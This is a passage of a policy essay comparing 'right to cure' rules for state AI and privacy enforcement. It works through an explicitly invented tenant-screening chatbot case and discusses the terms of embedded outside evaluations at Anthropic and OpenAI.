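Supporters see a cure period as a cheap way to teach companies a new law. The NAI, a trade group for online advertising companies, calls the right to cure useful in its guide *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws* while businesses work out what "so many new and different laws" require. Small firms probably benefit most, since large companies can pay lawyers to read each statute before it takes effect. Texas state representative Giovanni Capriglione put a cure period into both the state's privacy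 law and its AI law.

Cure notices can also bring quick fixes. In July 2021, a year into enforcement of California's privacy law, Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that 75% of the businesses that had received a notice acted to comply within the 30 days allowed. The rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation.

Supporters of a cure rule can also point to Texas's AI law. As Ferraro and Saber (2025) explain in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, the attorney general can demand documents from both the company that built a model and the one that uses it after a single complaint. The complaint doesn't have to be sworn or verified. Ferraro and Saber expect the law to put many companies under review and punish few of them. If an investigation is so easy to start, it seems fair to let companies fix minor problems before anyone sues.

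The talks can also be franker. Bayer (2025), a mediator in Austin, proposes that companies and the attorney general use the 60 days for confidential mediation, in which a company could explain its model without exposing trade secrets. Both sides would also save the cost of a lawsuit. Mediators would gain from this proposal, but a company probably would say more in private than in court. Bayer accepts that settlements must not hide widespread harm, and suggests publishing anonymised summaries to address this.

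### The case against

In 2019 Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, and state senator Hannah-Beth Jackson proposed a bill to remove the cure period, which they called a "free pass", from the state's privacy law. The bill failed, but the next year voters approved a ballot measure that ended the mandatory cure period starting in 2023. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, has objected to cure rights in other states, arguing that companies will know they won't be punished the first time they are caught.

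Suppose a company has a one in ten chance of being caught breaking a law, and the penalty is $50,000. Spending up to $5,000 on prevention would be worthwhile. If the company can cure a first violation without penalty, the threat of a fine gives it no reason to spend anything until it receives a notice. NAI gives a similar reason for letting cure periods expire, which is that legislators eventually expect companies to comply without waiting for a notice.

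A cure period doesn't protect a company that ignores the notice. The cosmetics retailer Sephora failed to fix its violations within California's 30 days and paid $1.2 million in 2022. But a company that does respond can escape a penalty for everything that happened before the notice. Its customers may get no compensation, and Texas doesn't require anyone to test whether the fix works.

Research on other kinds of regulation mostly favours penalties over warnings alone. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for water pollution by US paper mills reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, while sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that safety inspections of Pennsylvania factories reduced injuries by about a fifth, but only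 when they led to a penalty. Part of that difference may be because factories that weren't penalised had less to fix.

Neither study tested a cure notice, which is a warning with a threat. Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should start with persuasion and become harsher if it fails. Their argument supports giving a warning first, but it also requires the regulator to find out whether the warning worked.

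### One chatbot and five rules

The following case is invented, including its dates, costs, test results and penalties. A company with 12 employees screens tenants for small landlords. Its chatbot, which runs on a model rented from a supplier, collects applicants' details and tells them whether they are likely to qualify. In 1 of 500 conversations it advises a parent not to apply because the landlord doesn't take children. Federal housing law forbids landlords to exclude children, with a few exceptions such as housing for older people.

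The chatbot started on January 1, 2027 and has 500 conversations a day, so it gives this advice about once a day. By March 1, when the attorney general sends a notice, about 60 families have received it. The company has three possible responses:

- From March 3 it can add an instruction, which costs almost nothing and reduces the failure rate to 1 in 2,000.
- From March 4 it can have staff answer all questions about who qualifies, for $200 a day.
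- By May 10 it can get a fine-tuned model from the supplier for $15,000, with a failure rate of 1 in 50,000.

The company can only estimate these failure rates by testing, which costs $1,000 for every 3,000 simulated conversations. On July 12 the supplier offers a new version of its model that would bring the failure rate back to 1 in 500. If the company installs it, nobody notices the problem until a parent complains on August 11.

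The state treats the advice as a violation whatever the company intended, and the penalty can reach $50,000. Where a rule requires proof of a repair, the company has to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 5,000, which takes 15,000 conversations without a failure.

### A full right to cure

This is roughly the Texas rule. The company adds the instruction, runs 300 test conversations without a failure, and sends its letter on March 5. The attorney general then can't sue. The rule doesn't require any testing, and the unrepaired chatbot would have had a 55% chance of passing the test the company ran.

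The company has a strong incentive to respond quickly and almost none to pay $15,000 for a better repair. This rule is the cheapest for a small deployer, which can comply without a lawyer or an engineer, but it is also the easiest to exploit. A company could run several small tests and send only the one that shows no violation, or describe the violation so narrowly that a trivial change fixes it. When the flaw comes back in July, the company gets another notice and another 60 days to fix it.

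### Cure at the regulator's discretion

Under this rule, the attorney general decides whether to offer a cure period and on what conditions, somewhat as in Colorado's AI act. The attorney general asks for 3,000 test conversations with the old version of the model and 3,000 with the new one. The old version fails six times and the new one twice, a difference that could easily be chance. The attorney general therefore gives the company until mid-May, and closes the case after the fine-tuned model completes 15,000 conversations without a failure.

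This rule gives the company a reason to collect whatever evidence will persuade the official. A skilled official can ask for more evidence when the harm is serious and less when the company forgot a disclosure. But a small company can't predict what it will have to provide, while a large one can hire lawyers who know the office. Most state attorneys general are elected, so a company could also try political pressure. An overworked official might accept a poor repair to close the case.

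### Prompt repair as a reason for a lower penalty

Under this rule, a repair reduces the penalty but doesn't cancel it. The state halves the $50,000 penalty if the company stops the advice within three days, and takes off another $20,000 if the company shows within 90 days that its repair works. Starting March 4, the company has staff answer the questions. It installs the fine-tuned model on May 10 and finishes testing it on May 17, so it pays $5,000.

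Even a perfect response to a notice costs the company money, so it has a reason to test its chatbot before one arrives. But a small deployer has to pay even when it behaves well, and $5,000 matters much more to a firm with 12 employees than to its supplier. The state could base the penalty on revenue instead. Otherwise, a large company might treat the reduced penalty as an ordinary business expense and not try to prevent violations.

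### Separate deadlines

A single deadline treats switching off a function and repairing a model as the same job. The state could instead set four:

- containment within 3 days;
- diagnosis within 21 days;
- repair within 90 days;
- verification within another 30 days.

A company that meets all four requirements pays nothing. The screening company hands the questions to staff on March 4. On March 18 it reports that the model gives the same advice without the company's instructions, so the flaw is probably in the model. It completes the repair and testing in May, as before.

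The company has to stop the harm first, and then has a realistic amount of time to make the repair. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. But paying staff for 74 days costs $14,800, and a small company might give up the chatbot instead. A company could also abuse the longer deadline by choosing a containment measure that blocks little and then using all 90 days. The diagnosis deadline is hard to enforce, because a confidently worded but wrong explanation would meet it.

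### A provisional cure

In this version the attorney general accepts the cure but suspends the $50,000 penalty for 12 months. If the failure rate rises above 1 in 5,000 again, the company has to pay, without another notice or cure period. The company adds the instruction on March 3, but doesn't want to risk $50,000 on it, so it also buys and tests the fine-tuned model. In July it runs 3,000 conversations with the supplier's new version, finds six failures, and keeps the old one.

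The company now has a reason to keep testing after the attorney general closes the case. However, it faces a year of uncertainty and depends on its supplier, because it would have to switch off the chatbot if the supplier withdrew the old version. It could try to escape the penalty by relaunching the chatbot under another name, or by arguing that the new failures are a different flaw, as Waymo could have done after a remote worker gave one of its cars the wrong answer. The state can prevent the second tactic by defining recurrence as the same harm, whatever its cause. In this case, the harm is advising parents not to apply.

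### What each rule achieves

The table shows the expected number of conversations with unlawful advice from March 1 to August 10. If the company had done nothing, there would have been 163.

| Rule | Conversations with unlawful advice | Cost of repair and testing | Penalty by August 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full right to cure | 65 | $100 | None, and a new cure period begins |
| Regulator's discretion | 50 | $22,000 | None in this case, but up to $50,000 if the official had refused a cure |
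| Lower penalty for prompt repair | 34 | $34,800 | $5,000, with a second case likely |
| Separate deadlines | 34 | $34,800 | None, and new deadlines begin |
| Provisional cure | 20 | $21,000 | None, with $50,000 still suspended |
| Separate deadlines and a provisional cure | 4 | $35,800 | None, with $50,000 still suspended |

The last row combines separate deadlines, which prevent most of the harm during the repair, with a provisional cure, which prevents most of the harm after the update.

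These results depend on the assumptions. Without the July update, the lower penalty and the separate deadlines would each have allowed only about four of these conversations, compared with 20 under the provisional cure. If the instruction had worked perfectly, the $15,000 spent on the model would have been wasted. The full right to cure would then have been almost as good as any other option, though nobody would have known that without a longer test.

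None of the five rules helps the 60 families who received the advice before the notice. The state could require the company to search its logs of about 30,000 conversations and invite those families to apply. Some of the homes would be gone by then, so the state could also require compensation.

### Who tests, and with what access

The screening company ran its own tests in every version of the case. An official could check them with little inside access by holding several thousand conversations with the chatbot and recording which version of the chatbot answered. The official would need the company's internal records to learn whether it had hidden failed tests or trained the model on the test questions. In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies began giving outsiders access to some such records.

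In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

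Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, which sounds much broader than a few narrow categories. Readers therefore have to trust METR about the redacted evidence, much as an attorney general has to trust a company's cure letter, although METR has less reason to mislead.

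OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access and take no payment from the company. They will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models, and OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

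*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a four-month programme in which Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI and can publicly explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

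The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx made a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

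Critics also question whether testers who depend on a company's permission can be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

A cure rule could avoid some of these problems by letting the attorney general choose the tester, charge the company for the work, and forbid the company to withdraw access until the case closes. The attorney general could also read the complete report while the public reads a redacted one. Transluce has agreed to a similar arrangement, in which a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

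None of this would be practical for a screening company with 12 employees. It would make more sense for the supplier to have its model tested once for all its customers, and for each customer to test the product it had built. Customers would still have to trust the supplier's results. According to Marino and Lane, how to check another company's information without direct access to the thing described is an unsolved problem.

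How much access testers need depends on the flaw. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model can't catch dangers that arise earlier inside the company, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The unlawful advice to parents comes from a finished product, so an official could learn most of what matters by using it.

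### How low the failure rate has to be

At the limit of 1 in 5,000, the screening company's chatbot would turn away a family about once every ten days. At the same rate, a chatbot with a million such conversations a day would turn away 200 families a day. A state could instead limit the expected number of failures per month. That would require more of large companies, which can afford longer tests, but a small company's chatbot could fail in a much larger share of its conversations and still pass.

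Companies may want regulators to compare a chatbot with the people it replaces, as Waymo compared its cars with human drivers. If human letting agents gave the same unlawful advice in 1 of 200 conversations, an official might have good reason to pursue the agents first, but the chatbot's advice would still be unlawful. The limit should only determine when the attorney general may close the case, and a family that received the advice should still be able to sue.

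The rule also has to state in advance what happens if a test finds one failure. The fine-tuned model fails at a tenth of the permitted rate, but it would still have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 15,000 conversations. The state could then allow a test of about 24,000 conversations with at most one failure.

### When damage to other behaviour should count

Suppose the fine-tuned model also refuses more harmless questions about children, such as whether two children may share a bedroom. Out of 500 such questions, the old version declined 5 and the new one declines 30. Parents would now get worse service than other applicants, which could be unlawful discrimination in itself, so the attorney general should not accept the repair as it stands.

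A workable rule would count a regression against a cure only if it breaks the law or hurts the people the original rule protects, and would require the company to disclose any other regressions it finds. Nearly any new version of a model gets some things wrong that the old one got right, so companies could hardly ever complete a cure if every regression counted. For example, the attorney general has little reason to keep a case open because the chatbot has become slightly worse at describing local bus routes.

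### Whether containment is enough

The screening company might decide to have its staff permanently handle all questions about who qualifies. This would protect applicants from the chatbot's advice whatever flaws remained in the model, and the attorney general could reasonably accept it as a cure. The company should have to give notice and pass the test before letting the chatbot answer such questions again.

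If the chatbot sent only parents to the staff as a containment measure, they might wait longer for an answer than other applicants and lose homes as a result. The attorney general would also have to write to the supplier, because its other customers might be using the same model, and one customer's decision to stop using a function does not protect anyone else.

Containment is less suitable when people need the function. Turning off a medical alarm could do more harm than leaving it on with a known flaw, so a three-day deadline should allow exceptions when a company can show that containment would do more harm than the flaw.

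### Would companies stop looking for flaws?

A company that tests its chatbot may create evidence against itself, and stricter penalties make that evidence more dangerous. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR has acknowledged that requiring AI developers to disclose risks creates a similar problem, because it could encourage them to avoid discovering those risks. METR's suggestions include disclosing some information only to government bodies or trusted intermediaries.

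A lenient rule can discourage testing too, since the first violation carries no penalty. A better rule would treat companies that report their own flaws more leniently than those that wait for a notice. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done this since the 1990s. It usually waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The company doesn't qualify if the violation caused serious harm or if the same violation occurred at the same site in the previous three years.

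Short and Toffel studied this policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) and found that sites were more likely to report their own violations if the government had recently inspected or taken action against them. So strict enforcement and self-reporting can support each other. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because an inspector can often find a leaking pipe without the company's help, but a company may reasonably expect that nobody else will find a rare flaw in its chatbot.

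The state could also require regular tests, so that a company gained nothing by not knowing about a flaw. It would have to ask for the test results as well as proof that the company had followed a procedure. According to NAI, Tennessee's privacy law gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised privacy framework. A similar defence for AI could protect a company that had completed the required forms but never tested its model with a question about children.

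If the screening company had tested its chatbot before launch and reported the flaw, the company could have fixed it without a penalty and without turning away 60 families. But if it had found the flaw in February, those families' lawyers would have learned from its report exactly what had gone wrong. The state could encourage reporting by keeping such reports out of private lawsuits, but that would make it harder for the families to win compensation.
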